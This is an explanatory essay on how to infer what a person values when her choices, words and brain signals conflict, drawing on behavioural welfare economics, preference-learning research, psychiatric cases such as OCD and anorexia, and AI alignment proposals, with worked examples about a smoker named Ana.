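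Bernheim and Rangel show how much such cases weaken the ranking for a present-biased person. If every possible sequence of decisions counts, one plan ranks above another only if it is still better when present bias discounts its later benefits again in each period but discounts the other plan's only once. With a daily β of 0.95 and a δ of 1, a benefit 30 days away counts for 21% of its value in the first plan but 95% in the second. The method may therefore be able to rank plans for the coming week but not plans for retirement.

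The method never overrules a person's choice, which is its main attraction. If she picks an option from a set on some relevant occasion, no other option in that set ranks above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other ranking with this property makes fewer distinctions. If her choices never conflict, the method gives the same results as standard economics. But it gives no answer in many of the cases where people most need one, such as when a doctor asks whether a smoker would be better off abstaining tonight.

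The ranking also uses only choices, so it preserves conflicts between choices but can miss a conflict between what someone says and what she chooses. If Ana said she was against smoking but always chose it, even a day in advance, smoking would rank above abstaining.

Words and brain measurements can still affect the ranking indirectly. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know the traffic comes from the right. An analyst can reasonably ignore these choices and rely on the ones the visitors make when paying attention.

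They apply the same reasoning to addiction. In earlier work, they argued that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when cues linked to the drug are present. If that is true of cigarettes, an analyst could exclude the choice a smoker makes in front of an open packet, and abstaining would rank above smoking. The analyst would then be using brain evidence to exclude a choice rather than to estimate a value. This would require evidence that the smoker's forecast was wrong, because someone with a strong craving may still predict accurately how much she will enjoy a cigarette.

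Letting the smoker decide which of her choices should count would not settle the dispute, which is about whether choices made at a distance from the cigarette are better guides than choices made in the moment. She would have to decide before the evening, so her decision would itself be a choice made at a distance. A commitment contract has the same limitation, because she signs it in advance. Asking her to choose again at a higher level leads to the kind of regress that Watson found in Frankfurt's theory.

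Some rules for excluding choices favour one side even though they seem neutral. Suppose an analyst ignores decisions made in stages and keeps only those in which a person settles a whole plan at once. Bernheim and Rangel show that when someone divides her wealth over her lifetime, the best plans under this rule are exactly the ones she prefers in the first period. She can compare plans that differ from the start only at the start, because she can't later choose how much to have spent in the past. The rule doesn't settle whether to smoke tonight's cigarette, because smoking and abstaining can follow the same past, and a person can still choose between them tonight.

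The table compares the approaches. For the two-system model, it assumes that system 2 would rather abstain.

| Approach | Form of the conflict | Better option tonight | Reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias with the long-run criterion | The same benefits and costs have different weights at different times | Abstaining | The economist ignores β |
| Two systems | An automatic impulse opposes a considered plan | Abstaining | The modeller counts only system 2's preferences |
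| Unambiguous choice | Choices differ between occasions | Neither | The analyst counts both choices |

### Learning preferences from biased choices

Programs that learn preferences from choices usually treat a person's mistakes as random. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If his smoking is a mistake, he makes it repeatedly, and a program that treats mistakes as random will infer that he wants to smoke. Evans and colleagues point out that a model might predict his behaviour well but still fail to identify what he values.

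Their program models many possible people. Each has likes and dislikes, beliefs about the world, a strength of discounting and a degree of randomness, and may be unbiased, naive or sophisticated. The program calculates how probable the observed actions would be for each possible person, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which people are most likely.

In the main example, people walk around a map looking for lunch. The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each place offers an immediate reward and a delayed one, so donuts can be tempting now but less good later. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes a donut store, and she goes in. If she had simply wanted a donut, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer to her starting point. Beth avoids the store by taking a longer route to the café.

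The program infers that Alice either acts very randomly or is naive about temptation. If she is naive, she must value the café more than donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it. But she can't value it much more, or she would have walked past the store.

In another test, the program was given three episodes in which someone chose donuts twice and the café once. It gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people to judge the same episodes, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The researchers treat this as support for the program, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split.

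People in a separate group, who had no background information about Alice, most often explained the same actions without temptation. Some suggested that she didn't know the nearer donut store was open, and others that she preferred the second store. The program also ranked these kinds of explanation above time inconsistency.

A model with present bias would at least avoid the conclusion that Ana is indifferent to smoking. A program with a single reward reached that conclusion from fifty cigarettes and fifty statements against smoking. Suppose Ana has the same benefit, cost and β as the smoker above, and β in the reward-learning model is again 1. She would smoke in the moment 83% of the time and reject smoking in advance 92% of the time. The chance of observing both is 76%, compared with 25% if she were indifferent. Fifty such pairs would overwhelmingly favour present bias over indifference.

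However, the program's definition of a preference favours the long-run view. Evans and colleagues count a person as preferring the café if it offers more utility before any discounting. By the same definition, the smoker prefers to abstain, because the undiscounted value of her cigarette is −4. The program can estimate how biased she is, but the programmers decided in advance that her discounting is a bias and not part of what she values.

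Using other people's judgements as the standard has a similar problem. The judges may have assumed that people give in to donuts and not to vegetables. Repeating the test with the labels swapped would help show whether they did. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The program works because it is limited to a short list of biases. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer without such a list. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

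They assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observations would not help. Even then, any reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because there is always some planner that would turn it into the same actions. Ana's smoking, for example, has at least these three explanations:

- She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does.
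- She wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option by her own standards.
- She wants nothing at all and simply behaves this way.

Nobody would take the last two explanations seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that they can't be rejected in the usual scientific way, by pointing to simpler ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for any sensible account of Ana must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, and a few more lines are then enough to construct each of the three explanations above. All three are therefore among the simplest available, at least in any reasonable programming language.

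Simplicity is also no help in choosing between a sensible account of someone's values and its opposite. If one account is that Ana values her health and is bad at protecting it, a programmer can reverse the sign of everything she values and reverse the planner to match. The new account predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple, but it implies that Ana wants the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex than the absurd ones, because a full description of someone's biases would have to specify how strong each one is in each situation. For example, people offer different prices for goods after seeing irrelevant numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The mirror-image result does not depend on this conjecture, and is enough to show that an observer can't use simplicity to work out whether Ana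 wants to smoke or to abstain.

The practical risk is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to a machine that tries to help a person but knows nothing about her reward function. Whatever the machine does, for some possible reward function the loss is at least half the worst loss that any behaviour could cause.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. One approach Armstrong and Mindermann find promising is to assume at first that a person is rational apart from random errors, and then adjust the planner to fit her systematic mistakes.

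*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a more encouraging result for a narrower problem. It considers people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and whose preferences are a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. Suppose a smoker sees a doctor about a cough whenever she thinks the chance of a serious illness is above 5%. If she is deciding rationally, she regards missing an illness as 19 times as bad as making an unnecessary visit. If every cough were obviously harmless or obviously serious, an observer could learn nothing about this trade-off from her visits. Uncertainty can therefore make preferences easier to infer, and the paper proves that an observer can sometimes identify them exactly even when the person does not decide optimally.

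This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, who place no restrictions on the planner. If an observer allowed that a smoker might deliberately do the opposite of what she wanted, the observer could not infer her trade-off from her visits to the doctor. The 2021 result suggests that fairly weak assumptions can be enough for some decisions, but some assumptions are still needed.

### Whether further channels would help

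Ana says that she would rather not smoke, but her self-report is evidence of what she wants only under an assumption about how her wants produce her words. Speaking is also behaviour, and a planner can turn any reward function into any pattern of statements.

Suppose the observer considers two explanations equally likely: Ana wants to abstain but gives in to temptation, or she wants to smoke but is embarrassed to say so. Both predict her smoking equally well, so after her statement, the probability that she wants to abstain equals the rate at which the observer assumes people in her position report their wants correctly. It rises to 80% if the observer assumes a rate of 80%, stays at 50% if the assumed rate is 50%, and falls to 20% if it is 20%.

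Other evidence can support such an assumption. If Ana gives the same answer anonymously and buys nicotine patches with her own money, embarrassment becomes a less likely explanation. An observer who relies on these tests still assumes that people are more honest in private and that they spend money on what they want. Most people would accept both assumptions more readily than a general claim that Ana is honest, so the tests help, although the theorem still applies.

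Asking Ana which of her actions are irrational is not enough either. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people sometimes revise their view of what is rational after hearing an argument. People are also partly blind to their own biases. An observer would therefore need a rule for deciding which of Ana's assessments to use. These are good reasons to ask her several times and in different ways, but not to ignore what she says, particularly if her answers are stable.

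Unlike words and actions, brain measurements can provide evidence about the planner itself. Different brain processes might produce identical behaviour in two people. Suppose scans reliably showed that one signal in Ana's brain rose with how pleasant a cigarette was, that another rose with how harmful she believed it to be, and that both affected her choices. It would then be hard to maintain that she wants nothing and simply behaves as she does.

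The scans would still fit at least two explanations. Ana might value smoking and be held back by guilt, or she might value her health and be driven by craving. Both explanations predict the same two signals and the same choices. To decide between them, an observer would have to determine which signal represents what she values and which interferes with it.

A modeller can at least state this assumption and vary it. For Ana, the modeller could estimate the strength of both motives, then report one conclusion that counts only the motive she endorses and another that counts both. If both conclusions favoured offering her a nicotine patch, the modeller could recommend it without deciding which motive represents her values.

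## Deciding which side, if either, speaks for the person

If a researcher rules out the rival explanations and confirms that two of Ana's motives conflict, the researcher still doesn't know which motive represents what she values.

Inconsistency alone can't show which side speaks for the person. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could take either a mug or a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already received the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with money, so the difference looks irrational. But the data don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

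### Four rules

An assessor could trust reflection and treat what the person says she wants when she thinks calmly as speaking for her. Reflection lets her weigh next year's health against tonight's pleasure, while a craving is only for the cigarette. Frankfurt and Watson, for different reasons, looked for a person's own standpoint in her higher-order desires or considered judgements.

The assessor could instead *trust behaviour* and go by what the person does when she is free to do otherwise. People can easily profess values they don't hold, and those who claim to know what others really want have often used that claim to control them.

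One rule is to trust whichever motive is more stable over time and more likely to persist when the person has accurate information. This rule doesn't favour brain, behaviour or self-report in advance.

Finally, the assessor could record both motives without saying which matters more. Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation formalizes this approach for choices.

Each rule seems reasonable when the only case is Ana's. Other cases show where they fail.

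### An urge the person rejects

Denys describes a young mother with OCD who pictured strangling her daughter and washed her hands in response. She did not want to harm the child, and it is hard to doubt her. An assessor who trusts what a person endorses on reflection gets this case right.

An assessor who trusts behaviour will badly misjudge the mother. She avoids being alone with her daughter, which looks like indifference to the child, and she washes constantly, which looks like a love of washing. Declining to decide which side speaks for her is no better, because it treats harming the child as something she might value.

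Comparing how stable the two sides are doesn't help much here, because the thought returns as reliably as her horror at it. Considering what she knows helps more. If she knows that washing her hands does nothing to protect her daughter, she has little reason to wash them apart from the relief it brings.

Even so, the assessor shouldn't believe everything she says about herself. She also feared that the thoughts revealed who she really was, but she has much less authority on where her thoughts come from than on what she is for and against.

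Her objection is convincing because she takes no pleasure in the thought, it serves none of her other aims, and she would presumably object just as strongly if nobody could ever find out about the thought. These reasons will not hold in every case.

### A value that comes with an illness

People with anorexia nervosa eat so little that they seriously harm their bodies, and they intensely fear gaining weight. Unlike the mother's thoughts, the illness is often ego-syntonic. In *It Was Something Outside of Me, Controlling Me*, an interview study of young people, one participant recalled being treated for something she did not see as a problem or did not want to lose. Participants in *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* saw their thinness as a sign of self-control, hard work and achievement, but also said the illness stopped them living by some of their values concerning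 other people.

A patient like this may say that she wants to be thinner, eat accordingly, and perhaps show a matching brain response. An assessor who trusts reflection and one who trusts behaviour would then both conclude that she values thinness above her health. Leaving the ranking open does not help either, because the channels agree. Yet many people, including many patients, doubt this conclusion.

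The best evidence about patients' own views comes from interviews by the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues. For *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (Tan, Hope et al., 2006), they interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21 and gave them a standard clinical test of competence to refuse treatment. The interviews revealed difficulties with thinking and changes in values, and the researchers concluded that anorexia may impair competence in ways that traditional legal approaches miss.

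Tan, Stewart and colleagues interviewed 29 young women aged 15 to 26 who had anorexia or had recently had it for a larger study, *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (2010). All of them thought it right to impose treatment to save a patient's life. Many had resisted treatment at the time but were later grateful for it. One said that without it she would have carried on losing weight until she died, and that she now hated to think others might have left her "just because I said 'no'".

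This seems to show that the earlier refusals did not speak for these women, but gratitude after treatment is weaker evidence than it looks. If a treatment changes what people value, they will tend to approve of it afterwards whether or not it served the values they had before. The sample also came from treatment centres, so it left out anyone who had died and probably most of those who avoided treatment. The women also described their earlier attitudes from memory.

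Many of the women were still ill, which makes the result more persuasive. Their average body mass index was 17.7, below the normal range, and eight were inpatients. Recovery therefore can't fully explain why they all supported compulsion in an emergency. Few of them supported it for treating the illness when life was not at risk.

Some ethicists argue that the patient's wish to be thin is a "pathological value", which belongs to the illness and not to her. One reason, given in *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, a review of the debate, is that the value is likely to fade when the illness does. But the review also describes a difficulty: an illness can last so long that it becomes part of the patient's identity.

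A value's origin is not enough to discredit it. People also acquire values by becoming parents or losing a friend, and nobody dismisses those values because they would not otherwise have arisen. The assessor also cannot discount a patient's refusal by arguing that she must be incompetent because she has anorexia. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports that this reasoning has been criticised as circular. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Elzakkers and colleagues in which clinicians judged that 46 of 70 women had full mental capacity and 24 had diminished capacity.

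Judging a patient incompetent because her values are bad is also a problem, since clinicians are not supposed to decide which values are correct. *The ability to value* points out that many patients have conflicting values. A patient may care a great deal about being thin and also not want to die. An assessor can ask her about this conflict without first deciding that thinness is worthless.

*A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* quotes a patient with anorexia who did not want treatment but was aware of a "little voice deep down inside" that did. A patient may have learned to talk this way in treatment, because some therapists encourage patients to think of anorexia as separate from themselves. Her description is therefore not enough to show that the quieter voice is the real patient. The Hastings Center's *Study of women with anorexia nervosa finds inner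 conflicts* (2011) reports that the researchers who interviewed such patients considered it an open question whether those who make this separation recover better.

If an assessor trusts the better-grounded side, the answer depends on the period they consider. The wish to be thin may be the most stable thing about a patient over a month, but may turn out to have been an episode when seen over a lifetime. The women in the Elzakkers study were 27 years old on average and had been ill for nearly a third of their lives, so an assessor could not find out whether the value would last by waiting a few weeks.

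### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong because he was too weak to turn Jim in.

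Huckleberry Finn believes he should return Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he doesn't do it. This is a clear case of akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment. An assessor who trusts reflection would conclude that Huck values returning Jim and failed to act on that value. Most readers think Huck's actions show more of who he is than the beliefs he professed.

In his 1974 essay "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn", the philosopher Jonathan Bennett described the episode as a struggle between sympathy and a bad morality. He compared Huck, who gave way to his sympathy, with Heinrich Himmler, who praised his officers for overcoming theirs to carry out mass murder. Bennett concluded that people should check their principles against their sympathies, but not that sympathy should always win. For example, a mother should hand her frightened, sick child to a doctor even if she can hardly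 bear to.

For Bennett, Huck's sympathy is only a feeling, and all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Nomy Arpaly disagrees, arguing in "On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment" (2000) that people can respond to good reasons without recognising them as reasons. She imagines a graduate student who believes she should finish her doctorate in chemistry but grows restless and unhappy because the work does not suit her. If the student leaves on impulse, she may call herself irrational, although she has acted more sensibly than if she had followed her judgement. On Arpaly's account, Huck is moved by having seen Jim hope, worry and show affection like anyone else, even though he never concludes that Jim deserves to be free.

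If Arpaly is right, an assessor can look for signs that a motive responds to reasons. Huck's reluctance to betray Jim would presumably weaken if he discovered that Jim was planning to murder someone. A craving for nicotine hardly changes when a smoker learns that cigarettes are more harmful than she thought. So although both Huck and Ana act against what they say, there is more reason to think that Huck's action expresses something he cares about. An assessor who simply trusts behaviour reaches the popular verdict on Huck but cannot distinguish his case from Ana's.

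Huck's case can also mislead, because readers agree with what he did. Suppose a man sincerely believes in racial equality but avoids sitting next to black passengers on the bus. His behaviour contradicts his stated view, as Huck's does, but few people would say that his choice of seat reveals his true values and that his belief in equality is a mistake. An assessor who sides with Huck's behaviour and with this man's words may just be choosing the better morality each time. That may be a good way to decide what someone ought to do, but it doesn't show what he values.

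### A condemnation the person was taught

Daniel, a hypothetical man, is attracted to men. He grew up in a community that taught him to regard this as shameful, and he sincerely says that he wants to be rid of the attraction. It is ego-dystonic in the same sense as the mother's thoughts, so an assessor who trusts reflection should treat the two cases alike.

Psychiatrists once came close to treating people's distress about their sexual attraction, rather than the attraction itself, as speaking for them. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973, but its 1980 manual still included "ego-dystonic homosexuality", a diagnosis for people distressed by their attraction. The association dropped the diagnosis in 1987, after critics objected that the distress often resulted from how other people treated homosexuality.

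The usual tests for embarrassment would not reveal the problem, because social pressure has shaped Daniel's beliefs and not only what he admits to an interviewer. He would give the same answer anonymously, and he might even pay for treatment to change his orientation.

There are still differences between Daniel and the mother. Daniel may enjoy being close to a man and may have fallen in love with one, whereas she finds nothing to want in her thought. His objection may also rest on claims that he could check, such as that his attraction is an illness or that treatment would remove it. (Some people with OCD have intrusive doubts about their own orientation, so distress about the subject does not show by itself which kind of case an assessor is dealing with.)

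However, the assessor can't dismiss an objection just because the person learned it from others, since people learn most of their values that way, including honesty. Daniel might learn the facts, meet people who live differently, and still choose celibacy for religious reasons. He would then resemble the man in Watson's example who values sex but gives it up for a life he thinks better. His objection would be weaker if there were evidence that he holds it only because he fears losing his family, or because nobody has ever let him consider an alternative.

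Assessors are unlikely to be neutral about which side speaks for the person. In "Value Judgments and the True Self" (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people tend to see whichever side they themselves approve of as a person's true self. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to see a religious man's attraction to men as part of his true self. It would therefore be sensible to have assessors with different views judge the same case, and to treat their disagreement as a warning.

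The table gives the verdicts of the three rules that can favour a side.

| Case | Trust reflection | Trust behaviour | Trust the better-grounded side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother with OCD | She rejects both the thought and the washing | She likes washing and avoids her daughter | She rejects both, mainly because the washing protects nobody |
| A patient who identifies with her anorexia | Thinness matters more than health | Thinness matters more than health | The answer depends on the period considered |
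| Huck | He should return Jim | He wants Jim to go free | He wants Jim to go free, if a false moral belief counts as misinformation |
| Daniel | He should lose his attraction | The answer depends on whether he acts on it | The attraction counts, if his objection rests on fear or false claims |

The rule of trusting the better-grounded side does best overall, but mostly because it is vague. An assessor who uses it has to decide how long a motive must last and which beliefs count as mistakes, and the side they end up trusting depends heavily on those decisions.

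### The dispute about an inner rational agent

This rule rests on the assumption that once an assessor has removed a person's errors and lapses of self-control, a consistent set of preferences will remain. Economists have argued about this assumption for years.

When people choose inconsistently, behavioural economists often treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification", a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They object that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists use psychology to explain the faults but offer no psychological account of the agent inside.

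Their main argument uses an imaginary cafeteria customer called Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. It compares him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better for him, all things considered. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning when he follows his inclination and takes whichever is at the front. His choices can then depend on the display just as Joe's do, so removing Joe's limitations need not uncover a hidden preference.

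The same could be true of Ana. With perfect information, she would know what a cigarette does to her lungs and how much she would enjoy it, but she might still be unable to say which matters more. Perfect self-control would not help, because it would only enable her to carry out a decision she had already made.

Measuring which option makes Ana happier would not avoid the problem either. Infante and colleagues note that people's judgements of their own happiness depend on what they are paying attention to. Ana might therefore rate her life as a smoker quite differently after a question about her health than after one about her evenings with friends.

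Infante and colleagues concede that some choices are mistakes, as when someone who wants to pay less for electricity misreads a complicated tariff. They also think that a model with two systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. If Ana has tried to quit several times, she is more like this drug user than like Joe. Her attempts are then evidence that she herself aims to quit, so the assessor doesn't have to invent an inner agent with that aim.

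They also criticise Bernheim and Rangel's method because it too lets an analyst discard choices that a person made while her reasoning was impaired. Bernheim set out his later version of the method in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). Sugden then developed his criticisms in a book, and Bernheim answered them in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021).

Bernheim argues in his defence that his method does not need an inner rational agent. People may form their judgements only when they choose, and may form different ones in different settings. If a person's choices conflict without any misunderstanding, the analyst leaves the options unranked. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, also argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives Sugden's criticism if economists rethink why they measure welfare by people's choices.

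This is a good answer, but it offers much less than an assessor might have hoped for, because Ana may fully understand what smoking does to her. So although the two sides disagree about the future of welfare economics, neither would let an assessor call Ana's smoking a mistake just because it conflicts with what she says.

Sugden would prefer economists to judge policies by the opportunities they give people, without asking which preferences lie behind their choices. This approach works for Joe, who loses nothing if the cafeteria sells both cake and fruit. It works less well for a smoker who wants the shop to refuse to serve her next week, because she is asking for fewer opportunities.

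Infante and colleagues also suggest a more modest approach, which they call regularisation, for cases where a professional needs a consistent set of preferences in order to act. For example, a doctor may have an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey. She can reasonably construct a consistent set of preferences for the patient, as long as she does not claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. Anyone who has to give Ana a single score could do the same and label the score as a simplification.

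### Whether preferences are the right target

The same question arises for AI developers, who usually try to make a system satisfy its users' preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this is the wrong target. They hold that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and that a ranking of options loses much of what those values mean. They also deny that a rational person must be able to compare every pair of options. They propose that developers instead align an AI system with norms that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone it affects should be able to agree to.

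If an assessor records only that Ana prefers smoking by 0.5, nobody can tell that one of her motives is relief from craving and the other is concern for her health. If the assessor also records her reasons, a program can respond to both motives, for example by suggesting another way to relieve the craving. Her inability to rank smoking against abstaining also no longer looks like missing data.

Roles also make some decisions easier. If Ana tells a shopping assistant to order cigarettes but has asked a health coach to help her quit, the two could properly respond differently without either having to determine her true preference. People already expect a shopkeeper and a doctor to treat the same smoker differently.

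But the problem of conflict remains. A good assistant is supposed to respect its user's own goals, so when Ana asks the health coach for directions to the nearest tobacconist, it still has to work out what her own goals are. Norms can also be unjust. Most of Huck's neighbours would have agreed that a good companion returns a runaway slave. The proposal avoids this only because it requires the agreement of everyone affected, which would include Jim. Daniel's community might likewise agree on norms that he could reject only by leaving it.

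*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and others, calls for replacing preferences with "thick" models of value, which have enough structure to distinguish a person's lasting values from passing preferences. This distinction would help with an impulse purchase, but less with anorexia, where the wish an assessor has most reason to question may have lasted for years.

### What to ask before favouring a side

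None of the four rules works in every case, so an assessor has to look at the details of each conflict.

The assessor can begin by asking what each motive depends on and whether it would change if the person learned the relevant facts. Ana might object to smoking because she overestimates the risks, or smoke because she wrongly believes it is too late for quitting to help. The assessor should correct both kinds of error, since correcting only those that favour smoking would decide the matter in advance.

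Pressure can affect either side. A family may have taught someone to condemn a harmless desire, and a tobacco company may have spent heavily to make a harmful one attractive. Private interviews help when people are hiding their views. When they have absorbed the pressure, as Daniel has, it is more useful to ask what they think would happen if they changed their minds, and whether they know anyone who lives differently and is happy.

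How long each motive has lasted also matters, and so does what was happening when it changed. If a patient valued her friends and her studies for years and stopped only when she fell ill, that is some reason to give weight to her earlier values, though a weaker one if she has now lived by the new ones for a decade. Ideally, the assessor would have records from before the conflict began rather than rely on memory, because people tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were.

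The assessor should also show the person the disagreement and ask what she makes of it. Ana might say the cigarettes are a weakness and she would welcome help, or that she tells people she wants to quit because it ends the conversation. She might say she means both and doesn't want anyone to choose for her. Her answer is another self-report and may be wrong, but it adds information that the original scores lacked. Tan and colleagues quote a patient who thought doctors ought always to listen to why someone is resisting and "not to assume you know why".

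The last consideration is what happens if the assessor is wrong. Let p be the probability that a person's objection to a desire speaks for her. Let a be the harm of siding with the objection when it does not, and b the harm of siding with the desire when the objection does. Siding with the objection then does less expected harm if

p > a / (a + b).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the assessor should side with whichever motive is more likely to speak for the person. But if a patient with anorexia is close to death, and letting her die by mistake would be 20 times as bad as treating her by mistake, a probability of about 5% that she would on reflection want to live is enough to justify treatment. This may be why the women Tan and colleagues interviewed agreed about compulsion to save life but not about compulsion to treat the illness. A patient who dies loses the chance to decide later,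 and one of the women thought doctors should treat a dying patient "until you can make the decision".

The formula is easy to abuse, because an assessor who makes b large enough can justify overruling almost anyone. Few people would accept forcing smokers into treatment, even though smoking kills. The harm of coercion, including the damage to trust, therefore has to count as part of a. For the women in the interviews, how their parents and doctors treated them mattered more than whether they had been free to choose.

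In Daniel's case, the risks favour caution about his objection. Treatments that aim to change sexual orientation have no good evidence of success and can do serious harm. If an assessor declines to side with his objection and it turns out to be his considered view, he can still choose celibacy later.

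## Acting while the conflict is unresolved

An assessor often has to act before finding out which of a person's motives represents them. Suppose Ana tells a shopping app in the morning that she wants to quit smoking, then orders a packet of cigarettes from it that evening. The developers may not know whether her statement or her order represents her, but the app must either place the order or not.

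The table lists five ways to respond to a recorded conflict.

| Action | When it is the right choice | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the person | A wrong guess would cost her more than the interruption does | Her answers vary with the wording or the hour, or she answers only to get rid of the question |
| Offer a tool for binding or freeing herself | She recognises the conflict and wants to manage it | She would accept the opposite tool just as readily, or can't get out of the one she chose |
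| Choose a reversible action | Something must happen before anyone can ask her, and a delay does little harm | Nobody ever reverses it, or small steps add up to something permanent |
| Serve one side by prior consent | She asked for this when calm and informed, and expects to act against it in the moment | She objects on calm days too, or the system acts in situations she never agreed to |
| Do nothing | The disagreement is within the noise, or no available action would help | The existing arrangement already favours one side |

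Asking is the obvious first choice, but it is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that Ana's objection to smoking represents her position, and that siding with the wrong motive would do 10 units of harm in either case. Siding with the objection without asking has an expected harm of 4. If a question causes Ana 1 unit of annoyance and her answer is right 90% of the time, asking and following her answer reduces the expected total to 2. If a mistake would do only 1 unit of harm, the expected total is 0.4 for guessing and 1.1 for asking, so it is better not to bother her.

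The 90% is the hardest of these numbers to justify, because Ana's answer depends on how and when she is asked. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents the problem as a play about executives at an imaginary technology company. One wants to interrupt users now and then to ask how far they are doing what they most want to do. Another wants users to look back and rate how well each activity matched what their ideal self would do. A third objects that regret is a poor guide, since people might have regretted the alternative even more. The app could ask Ana in the morning and again in the evening, and keep both answers.

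A tool leaves the decision with the person. It can restrict her, as self-set limits on phone use do, or free her from an influence she hasn't agreed to. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a legal example of the second kind. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. A Dutch court ordered Meta to make this option easy to reach and to stop switching users back. A tool that keeps resetting is little use to someone in conflict, because she has to struggle with the same choice every time she opens the app.

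Whether an action can be undone depends on what follows it. A day's delay on Ana's order is easy to undo. One more packet may also seem a small matter, but a year of such packets isn't. Waiting can be irreversible too, as it would be for a patient close to death from anorexia. The assessor should therefore look at the whole series of actions that a policy will produce, not just the first.

A system that already ranks or recommends things can't easily avoid influencing a user's inner conflict. For example, a feed that orders posts by how likely the user is to click on them favours whichever motive produces clicks, even if its designers never considered the conflict.

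### Feeds for actual and ideal preferences

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a feed shows people what they would ideally want to read. They first asked 898 people to rate 52 social media posts of news articles by how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to.

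In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants went through 42 of the posts and indicated whether they were inclined to read each article now or save it for later. A program used these reactions to predict their actual and ideal preferences for the ten remaining articles. Each participant then received one recommendation, either the article with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or one picked at random.

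The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions led to different articles. If the three groups were about equal in size, they make up roughly 58% of those who received a personalised recommendation. For the rest, both predictions led to the same article, so a feed would not have needed to favour one prediction over the other. The ratings in the table are on a seven-point scale.

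| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

These results don't show which preference better represents what the reader wants, because each kind of recommendation did better on the questions closest to it. People who say they would ideally read about personal finance will probably also say that reading about it made them better off. The last row and the amount people said they would pay for the service are more neutral measures. Both favour the ideal recommendations, but the difference in the last row is small, and although people said they would pay 19% more, nobody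 had to.

The experiment also concerned a single article, which everyone had to read whether or not they had chosen it. Khambatta and colleagues had good reason to require this, since otherwise they would have compared only the people who liked the look of each article. But people on a real platform can leave if they find their feed worthy but dull, and the experiment can't show whether they would keep using such a feed for months.

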